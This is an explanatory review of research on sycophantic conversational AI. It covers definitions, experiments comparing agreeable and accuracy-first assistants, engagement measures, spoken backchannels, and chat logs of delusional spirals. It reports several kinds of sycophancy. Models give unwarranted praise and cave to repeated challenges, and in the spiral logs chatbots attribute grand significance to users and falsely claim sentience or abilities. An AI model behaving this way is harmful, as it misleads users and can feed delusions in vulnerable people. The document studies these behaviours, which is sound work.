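# Why People Engage More with Agreeable Conversational AI: Trust, Social Pressure and Training

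## What agreeableness and engagement mean in conversation with an AI

Conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and the voice assistants in phones and speakers, are programs that answer people in ordinary language, in text or aloud. Most now run on large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and then adjust so that the answers suit users. These assistants often agree with their users, sometimes more than the facts justify, and in several experiments people have liked them better for it. Researchers disagree about why, partly because they use "sycophantic", "trusted" and "engaged" to mean different things in different studies.

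Suppose a woman tells a voice assistant that she plans to leave her job in the spring and put her savings into a second-hand coffee van. The assistant replies that the timing sounds good and that a van costs far less to run than a shop. "Yeah, exactly," she says, and talks for another ten minutes about where she would park it.

Her "yeah, exactly" could have several explanations, and a recording of the conversation would sound the same under each. She may believe that the assistant knows something about small businesses, and so take its approval as evidence. She may be saying it out of politeness, because the assistant has just been kind about her plans. She may simply enjoy hearing the plan approved, whether or not she believes the approval. And if earlier users rated replies like this one highly and the developer trained the model on their ratings, the reply was already likely to please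 her before she spoke.

### Agreement, praise and sycophancy

An agreeable assistant is one that tends to affirm what the user says, in content, tone or both. Psychologists use "agreeableness" more broadly, for one of five major human personality traits, which includes kindness and cooperation. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) studied 395 participants to test how far such traits carry over to chatbots. They found that agreeableness carries over in part, while extraversion did not emerge as a distinct dimension. An assistant could be agreeable in the psychologists' sense, patient and considerate, and still tell the woman that her figures are wrong.

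Sycophancy is a narrower term. It means agreement or praise that is given because it pleases the user and that goes beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from five dictionaries, most of which describe insincere flattery of the powerful for the flatterer's own gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the definition. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody can observe an intention in a model's output, so researchers treat sycophancy as a pattern of behaviour produced by training on human approval. "Because it pleases the user" therefore refers to how training shaped the model's replies and doesn't imply that the model wants to please.

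Researchers agree on little beyond that. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% thought sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. Most of the experts counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophancy, but they were divided over softened criticism and a reassuring tone. The choice of definition affects measurement. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which counts how often a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers personal advice.

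Where a question has a right answer, excessive agreement is easy to define. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a false claim, and as genuine when the claim is true. The coffee van example has no right answer to check against. For such cases, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a preference; the reply moves towards that cue; and the move makes the reply less accurate, less cautious or less complete. The woman gave a cue and the assistant moved towards it, so whether its reply was sycophantic depends on the third condition, for instance on whether it should have mentioned permits and winter trade. The rule has been tried on only 48 items, so it is more a proposal than a proven test, but it rightly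 requires showing that agreement made the reply worse.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive praise by scoring the praise in a reply, *P*, and estimating how much the occasion warrants, *W*. The excess is max(0, *P* − *W*), so a reply that praises too little scores zero. *W* rises the more the quality of the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. Strong encouragement for a correct sum is therefore fitting for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning and in 0.3% on chemistry. The measure still depends on human judgement, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies for excessive praise agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

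### Stance and demeanour

A model can praise someone while disagreeing with them, and it can agree without a word of praise. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, who crossed the two in an experiment on trust, call them stance and demeanour. Stance is the position an assistant takes on the matter under discussion, which may or may not shift towards the user's. Demeanour is the manner in which it speaks, such as complimentary or neutral. The woman with the coffee van could hear any of these four replies:

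| | Complimentary demeanour | Neutral demeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Stance shifts towards the user's | "What a brilliant plan! You've clearly thought hard about this, and a van is the smart way in." | "A van has lower fixed costs than a shop. Demand for takeaway coffee supports the plan." |
| Stance stays balanced | "I love how carefully you've worked this out! A van does save on rent, though permits and winter takings could still sink it." | "A van has lower fixed costs than a shop. Takings may fall in winter, and permits can be hard to get." |

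The reply at the top right is the hardest to detect. It leaves out everything that counts against the plan, but it contains no flattery and each sentence may be true. Sun and Wang produced this kind of shift by instructing a model to stress only the benefits of driverless cars when talking to people who favoured them, and only the risks when talking to people who did not.

A study that changes stance and demeanour together cannot show which of them people respond to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by giving its affirming, neutral and challenging assistants identical instructions on tone and varying only how they treat the user's views. Studies rarely separate the two perfectly. Sun and Wang concede that their neutral assistant was also more formal than the complimentary one, so formality could partly explain a difference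 between them.

A default assistant is a model used as supplied, with no added instruction to agree or to challenge, but it can still agree with users often. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions and ran each version through a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers match opinions the user has expressed. The default version agreed 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% when instructed to put accuracy first and 89.5% when instructed to put agreement first. An experiment that compares a sycophantic assistant with a default one may therefore be comparing two assistants that both agree with users most of the time.

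### Self-image and ordinary warmth

Users often ask for advice, and their self-image is often at stake when they do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ELEPHANT, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. Positive face is the wish to be affirmed, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. Social sycophancy means protecting either one too much. An assistant can do this without endorsing any stated opinion, by reassuring without criticising, siding with the user in a quarrel, hedging, suggesting only ways of coping, or accepting a doubtful premise.

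One of their examples comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top human reply blamed the poster, but GPT-4o found the poster not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable". On a separate set of open-ended questions, eight models offered emotional validation (language that affirms what the user feels) in 76% of replies on average, against 22% for human advisers. They accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, against 60% for the advisers. These gaps show that models protect face more than people do. They don't show whether the models do it too much or the human advisers too little, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers to these questions as the correct ones.

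Warmth and politeness are not sycophancy in themselves. Under Li and colleagues' rule, an assistant that acknowledges a user's distress and still gives sound advice is not sycophantic, because the user loses no information. In practice, though, warmth and sycophancy tend to occur together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth made wrong answers more likely, and more likely still when the user had stated a belief. Raters recruited by Rehani and colleagues also tended to find sycophantic chatbots more empathetic, but their reactions varied with the type of sycophancy. They viewed excitement favourably and obsequiousness unfavourably, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. When a study finds that people like a "sycophantic" assistant, they may be responding to its enthusiasm.

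### What people say and what they do

Stated engagement is users' reported enjoyment, satisfaction and willingness to use the assistant again. Behavioural engagement is what users do, which researchers can count without relying on self-reports.

| Measure | Kind | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of enjoyment or satisfaction | Stated | Whether the answers were any good |
| Intention to use again | Stated | Whether the person comes back |
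| Number of turns | Behavioural | Whether the turns went on repairing misunderstandings |
| Words spoken or typed | Behavioural | Whether the user was explaining the same thing twice |
| Time spent | Behavioural | Slow reading, pauses, distraction |
| Return visits | Behavioural | Why the person returned |

The names of measures can be misleading. Sun and Wang's measure of "behavioral intention" consists of questionnaire items such as "I intend to continue using the LLM agent in the future". They also count it as one part of trust, although a person may plan to reuse an assistant that they find amusing but would never rely on. Participants in Rehani and colleagues' study read somebody else's conversation with a chatbot, then stated how willing they would be to talk to it. Such answers are better evidence of people's impressions than of their habits.

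Ratings also depend on people's expectations and on how the question is worded. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. For the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that make small talk, the organisers recruited over 2,000 people to rate conversations specifically on how engaging they were. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that their average score was significantly lower than the average from Alexa users in general.

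Behaviour seems a more reliable measure of engagement, and software can record it in fine detail, down to keystrokes, deletions and mouse movements. Companies usually care most about conversation length and retention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a study on the Chai chatbot platform, defines mean conversation length as the total number of user messages divided by the number of sessions, and day-30 retention as the fraction of users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Retention is closer to what most people mean by engagement, but it is harder to measure because the same group of users has to stay with the same chatbot for the whole month, so laboratory studies seldom include it. Many laboratory studies also limit conversation length. Naveed and Fain, for example, capped their policy discussions at seven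 turns, so the number of turns can't distinguish a participant who would have continued to twenty from one who would have stopped at seven anyway.

A long conversation may mean interest, confusion or a failed task. The Alexa Prize organisers knew that people take extra turns to rephrase when a chatbot misunderstands them, but after checking a sample of conversations they judged the effect negligible in their data. The effect is harder to dismiss for assistants that help with a problem. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) notes that a chatbot's poor questions can lengthen a conversation and incisive ones can shorten it. In that study, perceived helpfulness dropped once conversations reached seven turns. Ratings of one Alexa Prize entrant rose with the number of turns and then fell, which *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) tentatively attributes to the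 bot running out of new material.

A long conversation doesn't prove that the user benefited, either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from people whose conversations with chatbots fed delusions. Some of them exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. These users would have seemed highly engaged if judged by message count.

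An assistant could raise engagement by one behavioural measure while lowering it by another. In the logs of Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran before the current generation of assistants, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the people with the longest sessions came back less often.

In speech, another sign is the affirmative response, a user's "yes", "right" or "mm-hm", which may signal agreement, attention or politeness. Some of these are backchannels, short signals that invite the speaker to continue. Affirmative responses are easy to count, but the count alone does not show that the user agreed.

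### Four explanations

Trust is a willingness to rely on an assistant because one believes it is competent, honest or well-meaning. According to the trust explanation, people take agreement as a sign that the assistant understands the matter or is on their side, and they keep talking to it because they expect its answers to be useful.

Social pressure is the discomfort people feel about disagreeing, interrupting or leaving, either because it seems rude or because they know somebody is watching. A long line of research on computers as "social actors" suggests that people bring the habits of human conversation to machines. On the social pressure account, they agree and keep talking to avoid a little awkwardness, whatever they think of the answers.

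Preference tuning trains a model to give responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate more highly. If raters tend to favour agreement, tuning makes assistants agree more. Users then get replies that training has already shaped to win approval and keep them talking.

The remaining explanation is that people enjoy validation for its own sake, as they enjoy compliments. They keep talking to get more of it, even from an assistant whose judgement they would not rely on.

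Studies often measure social presence, the sense of being in the company of another person. Strong social presence could make an assistant seem more trustworthy, but it could equally make contradicting the assistant more awkward, so it is easy to read too much into this measure.

Preference tuning explains why assistants agree, while trust, social pressure and enjoyment explain why people respond to agreement as they do. Evidence that training makes models sycophantic is therefore not evidence against any of those three explanations. The training explanation needs at least one of them, because something must have led the raters to favour agreement. The three can also operate together. The woman with the coffee van may half believe the assistant, feel that it would be rude to cut it short, and like what she hears, and the model she is talking to may have been trained on earlier users' ratings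 to express approval.

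## Whether people really engage more with assistants that agree

People rate an agreeable assistant more highly than one that puts accuracy first, but there is much less evidence that they talk to it for longer. In two experiments that recorded both ratings and behaviour, people talked nearly the same amount whichever assistant they had. The best evidence that flattery goes with long conversations comes from the chat logs of 19 people whose use of chatbots had gone badly wrong, and it can't show which caused which.

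### Lower ratings for an accurate assistant

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was the default. The accuracy-first assistant was told to correct mistakes, hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it, and stay respectful. The mildly sycophantic one opened with agreement and raised any concern gently. The strongly sycophantic one never contradicted the user and gave way whenever the user pushed back.

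Naveed and Fain ran all four through several published tests of sycophancy. The last row of the table comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It shows the share of answers that were correct after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

| | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
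| Accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

The default assistant was again quite agreeable, and on one test it was slightly more agreeable than the assistants instructed to please. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the default gave it warmer feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed any difference, compared with 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic assistant. All four assistants scored between 53% and 55% on a general-knowledge test in which users expressed no opinion, so the instructions changed how readily the model deferred but had little effect on its knowledge.

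In the first of two experiments, 200 people in the United States talked with an assistant about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person used the same randomly assigned assistant for all three discussions. After each one, they rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation.

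The accuracy-first assistant did worst. After adjusting for the topic and people's initial views, Naveed and Fain found that it scored 0.78 points below the default on respect, 0.64 below on satisfaction and 0.52 below on trust, which are large gaps on a scale from one to five. It also scored below both sycophantic assistants on respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three ratings.

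The assistants differed in demeanour as well as stance. The accuracy-first instructions included "Skip unnecessary praise and filler" and a preference for brevity, while both sycophantic assistants had instructions to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to the way the assistant expressed it.

Familiarity may also have played a part. Half of the participants used chatbots every day, and most of those chatbots presumably behaved more like the default assistant than the accuracy-first one. An assistant that seldom praises and often objects may have seemed odd to them, whether or not they found it disrespectful.

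People's confidence in their opinion also fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% of those with the default. This result is less secure than the ratings, because the overall test across the four assistants narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined (p = 0.056). If it holds up, it suggests that some people were less satisfied because they had lost a little confidence in their opinion.

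### What the number of exchanges can show

Naveed and Fain measured engagement by counting exchanges, each consisting of one user message and one reply. People averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the accuracy-first assistant, which they liked least, compared with 3.38 with the default, 3.41 with the mildly sycophantic one and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one. The differences were not significant (p = 0.708).

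This is weak evidence that agreeableness makes no difference, partly because the experiment left participants little room to differ. Conversations were capped at seven exchanges, and the instructions asked for at least four. A software fault let some people stop sooner, and many evidently did, since the average was below four. Everyone received the same $6.67 regardless of how much they wrote, so participants who wanted to finish quickly had no reason to keep talking, however pleasant the assistant was. The number of exchanges may therefore reflect how people complete paid surveys more than how much they enjoyed the conversation.

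The software also screened each message before passing it on. It rejected "ok", "I agree" and any other agreement given without a reason, and didn't count these messages towards the required exchanges. This kept out people who were only clicking through, but it also removed the short affirmative replies that an agreeable assistant might be expected to draw. The experiment therefore can't show whether people said "yes" more often to the assistants that agreed with them.

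The other difficulty is the number of participants needed. Researchers comparing two groups often use the rule *n* = 16/*d*², where *n* is the number of people needed in each group and *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. With that many people, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of exceeding it.

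Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per assistant. Solving the rule for *d* gives √(16/50), or about 0.57, as the smallest difference they could reliably detect. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one, so they could easily have missed a medium difference. Detecting a small one would take 400 people per assistant.

The rule is slightly too strict here because it assumes one observation per person, and each participant held three discussions. Averaging the three removes some of the chance variation, and it removes more when a person's discussions are less alike. If the discussions were unrelated, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.33. With a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 0.46, and if each person behaved identically in all three it would stay at 0.57.

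If discussion length had a standard deviation of one exchange, the experiment could have missed a real difference of nearly half an exchange, in conversations that averaged 3.4 exchanges. Under the same assumption, reliably detecting the largest observed gap, 0.29 exchanges between the accuracy-first and strongly sycophantic assistants, would require about 190 people per group, with one discussion each.

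The result does count against a strong link between ratings and behaviour. Judging by its confidence interval, the gap in respect ratings between the accuracy-first and default assistants was more than one standard deviation of people's average ratings. With 50 people per assistant, the study was large enough to detect a difference of that size, relative to its own spread, in the number of exchanges. Agreement could still have a modest effect on conversation length, in either direction, but length is unlikely to simply follow the ratings, at least in discussions this short and constrained.

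In a second experiment, another 198 participants each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised each email with advice from one of the four assistants, which could comment on a draft but not rewrite it. Participants had to ask for feedback at least twice. They averaged 3.06 exchanges per email, with no significant difference between assistants (p = 0.985).

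People advised by the accuracy-first assistant did lengthen their emails more, by 14.7 words on average, against 8.9 with the default, 6.7 with the mildly sycophantic assistant and 8.8 with the strongly sycophantic one. Only the gap between the accuracy-first and mildly sycophantic assistants was statistically significant. The most obvious reason is that criticism gives a writer something to fix. Whether the extra words count as engagement is debatable, since a person can work through a list of corrections without much interest. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. Still, by this measure, people put in the most effort with the kind of assistant that participants in the other experiment had liked least.

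### Ten thousand short conversations

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between savings and a share fund, and how many tedious counting jobs to take on for 25 cents each. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to a chatbot before making a final choice, and for others they chose without one.

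Every participant talked to two styles of chatbot, in random order and without knowing which was which. The first was told to be friendly and concise, but not whether to agree or disagree, so it was close to a default assistant. The second was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Conlon and Schwardmann had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the transcripts and count the considerations the chatbot raised for and against the person's leaning.

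| | Default style | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user's leaning | 62.0% | 77.3% |
| Messages from the user | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Words from the user | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| Length in minutes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Conversations ended before the time limit | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| Number of conversations | 5,030 | 5,009 |

People behaved almost identically with the two styles. The difference in the number of messages is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference in words is smaller. Both average lengths round to 3.0 minutes, so they differ by no more than six seconds. With roughly 5,000 conversations in each style, the rule for sample size gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. That figure is approximate because each person contributed several conversations, but the experiment was large enough to reveal any difference of practical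 importance.

Two conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann reproduce suggest how agreement might shorten a discussion, by leaving the person with nothing further to say. The default-style chatbot told one participant, who was inclined to take on many counting jobs, that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. The participant asked how long each table would take, worked out the pay and wondered whether pretending to hunt for needles in a haystack would make the work more fun, sending ten messages in all. The more sycophantic chatbot told another participant, who was inclined to take on few jobs, that this was sensible. That participant replied "Yes, I agree", added that the task seemed tedious, and after one more reply said thank you and stopped. The averages show that this contrast was not typical.

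Conversations were again restricted in length, this time to between two and a half and four minutes. That left participants only 90 seconds in which to show a preference for staying, although most stopped before the upper limit, which suggests that they had said what they wanted to say. They also had a reason to keep writing to either chatbot, because they knew that a bonus would go to the half of participants whose conversations were the most "engaged and on-topic". The experiment shows that extra agreement doesn't lengthen a brief conversation about a set task, but it can't show what happens when someone opens a chatbot with nothing in particular to decide.

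Return visits are harder to study in a laboratory, but Conlon and Schwardmann used a partial substitute. After each conversation, they asked participants whether they would like a future one to be with the same chatbot or a different one. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these answers would determine which chatbot they met in a later task. Because the answers could affect what happened next, they are better evidence than a general statement of intention, though weaker evidence than a person coming back unprompted a week later.

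In about 65% of the answers, people wanted the same chatbot again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic style, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. On a five-point scale, people also rated that style 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. These effects are tiny, and the choice of model mattered more. Half of the conversations ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and people were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again after talking to GPT-5.2.

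Taken with Naveed and Fain's ratings, this suggests that people's liking for agreement levels off. People rated a less agreeable assistant lower than the default, but didn't rate more agreeable ones any higher. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the rating scale could be the cause, because the default already averaged 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction and had little room to rise. The scale can't be the cause in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where usefulness and enjoyment both averaged about 3.5.

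Conlon and Schwardmann propose that companies have already adjusted their models to the level of agreement users prefer. When the two researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend towards more agreement since 2024. Their finding that people don't want even more agreement is therefore not evidence that people would be content with less. They did not test an assistant that challenged its users, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have stopped using one.

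### Agreement and people's choices

Part of the worry about agreeable assistants is that people who enjoy talking to them will be carried further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann designed the experiment mainly to test this. They compared people who were initially leaning up, for instance towards sending the stranger more money, with people who were leaning down, and estimated the equation

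Choice = α + β₀ · Up + β₁ · (Chat × Up) + β₂ · (Chat × Down) + error

where "Up" and "Down" record the person's first leaning and "Chat" records whether they talked to a chatbot. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of the conversation on people who leaned up, and β₂ is its effect on people who leaned down. The difference β₁ − β₂ shows whether talking to the chatbot drove the two groups apart, in which case it is positive, or brought them closer together.

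For the default-style chatbot, β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was 0.103, measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat. Each group moved towards the other, for a difference of −0.216. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the groups would move apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was −0.033, too small to distinguish from no effect.

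The most likely reason is that an agreeable chatbot can still be informative. More than a third of the considerations the default-style chatbot raised went against the person's leaning, and the person may have overlooked those before. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Across tasks, the balance of considerations for and against predicted the effect on choices better than ratings of how flattering the chatbot was. Participants evidently took in what it told them, including points they hadn't asked to hear.

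People can therefore go along with a friendly assistant in conversation and still act against their first inclination. A warm exchange doesn't prove that the user was persuaded, or that the warmth held their attention. When participants could say which tasks they would rather discuss with an AI, they tended to pick complicated ones and ones with a right answer. They also picked tasks for which they later rated the conversation more useful and enjoyable, so in this setting at least, people seem to have wanted help.

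Most of the tasks, however, such as deciding how many counting jobs to accept, had little to do with anyone's self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that agreement may have stronger effects where a person's identity or pride is involved, and the woman with the coffee van has far more at stake than their participants did.

### Conversations that went on for months

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 19 people who had a great deal at stake and no time limit. They had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. Half of these conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

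The researchers defined 28 codes for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had a model label every message with them. Six codes describe kinds of sycophancy, such as praising the user's ideas, explaining away evidence against them, or claiming that other people admire the user. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one kind of sycophancy. In 37.5% of all their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for instance by describing a user's idea as worth billions of dollars.

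To see which messages went with long conversations, they ran a regression for each code, with every message as a separate observation. In outline it has the form

log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* · (code present) + *c* · (relative position) + error

Relative position is how far through the conversation the message came. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient of *b* means that messages with the code have e^*b* times as many messages after them as comparable messages without it. A coefficient of 0.69 would mean twice as many.

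The doubling after expressions of romantic interest, mentioned earlier, comes from this regression. The seven codes with the largest effects also included the chatbot's claims to be sentient or to have abilities it lacked, and grand significance, which makes the last of these the clearest link between sycophancy and conversation length in these logs. But telling someone that their idea will change history is an extreme kind of sycophancy, and this doesn't show that the link holds for everyday agreement, such as saying that a four-day week sounds sensible.

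The regression also doesn't show that grand praise kept anyone talking. If a message comes a fraction *p* of the way through a conversation of *N* messages, *N*(1 − *p*) messages remain. Among messages at the same relative position, the number remaining depends only on *N*, so the regression in effect shows that grand praise is more common in long conversations than in short ones. This could be because praise made people stay, but the same pattern would appear if people already absorbed in a theory of their own talked for hours and drew more and more extravagant praise as they went.

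The order of events in the logs doesn't establish what caused what, because users and chatbots responded to each other. For example, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. According to the paper's abstract, romance and claims of sentience "could promote or result from user over-engagement". But its conclusion states that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which correlations like these can't establish.

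Some of the labels are also unreliable. The model agreed moderately well with human readers across all codes (a kappa of 0.57), but its agreement on the chatbot's false claims about its own abilities was barely better than chance (0.08). That code is one of the seven with the largest effects, but its apparent link with long conversations deserves little weight.

The people in the study were also very unusual. They came forward, many through a support group, because they or their families believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. About four-fifths of the messages whose model could be identified came from conversations with GPT-4o. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users. People who received the same lavish praise, found it ridiculous and ended the conversation would not appear in the data, and nobody knows how many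 of them there are.

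## Affirmative replies and attention in spoken conversation

Most of the evidence so far comes from typed conversations, in which people have to decide to send each message. In speech, they also say "yeah", "right" and "mm-hm" with little thought. These words are better evidence of listening than of agreement, although people can say them without listening, such as when they read their post during a phone call.

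### What a spoken "yes" can do

Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk in detail, down to the length of the pauses. Emanuel Schegloff, a founder of the field, examined the listener's "uh huh" in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982). A listener who says only "uh huh" when someone else could start speaking passes up the chance to say more. The speaker takes this to mean that the listener expects the story or explanation to go on, and continues. Schegloff called such words continuers.

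The listener also had a chance to ask what the speaker meant and didn't, so the speaker can reasonably infer that nothing was unclear. Inferring agreement goes further, because the listener may be waiting to hear the whole plan before objecting.

People also say "yes" to acknowledge information, agree with an opinion, or end a topic. Their choice of affirmative word gives some clue to their purpose. Gail Jefferson, another conversation analyst, noticed in the 1980s that some people say "mm-hm" when they are content to keep listening and "yeah" when they are about to speak.

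In *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984), Anita Pomerantz studied how people respond to opinions, such as that the weather is lovely. Agreement usually comes at once and is often stronger than the original remark. Disagreement tends to come late, after a pause or a "well", and frequently starts with partial agreement. Someone who offers an opinion invites agreement, so disagreeing is awkward, and the delay gives the first speaker a chance to back down before anyone has openly disagreed. The pattern reverses when people criticise themselves, because a quick "yes" to someone who says she is hopeless with money would be rude.

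The table below codes six of her replies in an invented conversation with the voice assistant.

| The assistant has just said | Her reply | What the reply does | Does she agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are two things to sort out before spring." | "Mm-hm." | Lets the assistant continue | There is nothing to agree with yet |
| "First, you'll need a pitch, and councils usually charge for one." | "Right." | Acknowledges the information | Unclear |
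| "Are you still there?" | "Yes." | Answers a question about the line | No opinion is at issue |
| "A van is cheaper to run than a shop." | "Yes, much cheaper." (at once) | Agrees, more strongly than the assistant | Yes |
| "So you could open in January." | "Yeah… well, January's pretty dead." (after a second) | Disagrees, gently | No |
| "Insurance is worth a look too." | "Yeah, yeah. Okay, I'd better get on." | Closes the topic | Unclear |

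All six replies contain an affirmative word, but only one clearly agrees with an opinion. A program that looked for affirmatives would count all six as agreement, including the one in which she disagreed. It could also miss real agreement. If she had answered the fourth remark with "Oh, miles cheaper", she would have agreed just as strongly without saying "yes".

Software can make the fifth reply look even more like agreement. Many voice assistants treat a short silence as the end of the user's turn. Because people tend to pause before disagreeing, the assistant may start talking between the user's "yeah" and her "well". She might then let the point go, leaving only the "yeah" in the transcript.

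### How voice systems infer attention

A microphone cannot record attention, so researchers and developers infer it from other signs. A quick reply suggests that the user was following. *RESPOND* (Lee, Andrist and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people enjoy conversations with each other more when responses come faster. With an assistant, however, part of any delay may come from the network, and a user may also reply slowly because a good question needs thought.

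Tracking gaze and facial expression requires a camera, and many people use voice assistants because they want to look at something else. Someone chopping onions may be listening closely without ever turning towards the device. Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. They can mean impatience, but Lee and colleagues point out that people also talk over each other to help a conversation along, for instance by finishing a sentence or adding an example.

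Talk time is simple to measure. Lee and colleagues divide a recording into *N* short frames and calculate two ratios for each person:

*c*(bc) = frames spent backchannelling / *N*

*c*(tc) = frames spent speaking, apart from backchannels / *N*

If a user spends 30 seconds of a ten-minute conversation on replies such as "mm-hm" and three minutes on other speech, these make up 0.05 and 0.30 of the conversation. The two ratios describe the user's conversational style well enough, but a fascinated listener and one who wants to end the call could produce the same numbers.

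The ratios also depend on how one identifies a backchannel. Lee and colleagues trained their system using the CANDOR corpus, which contains over 850 hours of video calls. For this corpus, a program picks out short utterances, usually under three words, that consist mostly of listed words such as "yeah" and don't begin with a phrase such as "I'm". This is a sensible way to find a listener's brief acknowledgements, but it doesn't record whether the listener agreed.

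Most voice assistants still use what Lee and colleagues call "pause-and-respond", waiting for the user to fall silent before answering. If a user murmurs "right" while the assistant is speaking, the assistant may not hear it, or may mistake it for an interruption and stop mid-sentence. In full-duplex speech, both sides can talk and listen at once, as people do on the telephone. A full-duplex system can recognise "mm-hm" as encouragement and keep talking, and it can say "mm-hm" itself while the user speaks.

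This makes users' backchannels easier to observe, but it also means the assistant's own behaviour can affect them. *RESPOND*, an experimental system built by Lee and colleagues, predicts at nearly every word whether a listener would acknowledge the speaker, try to take the turn or stay silent. Its designers can adjust how often it acknowledges the speaker and how readily it tries to take the turn. If one assistant says "mm-hm" every few seconds and leaves long gaps, and another talks without a break, their users will have different opportunities to say "yeah". The number of affirmative replies could then differ because of the settings, even if the users were equally attentive.

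### Twelve minutes with GPT-4o

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) examined sycophancy in speech. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, before and after the experiment's main task. In that task, 452 participants discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o, while the other 164, the control group, recorded their views without an assistant.

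In some conversations, GPT-4o had no assigned position. In others, it was instructed to support either the view that feminism had not gone far enough or the view that it had gone too far, and to keep to that view "if tenable". It was never instructed to flatter or persuade anyone. The conversations could last up to 12 minutes and averaged 10.4.

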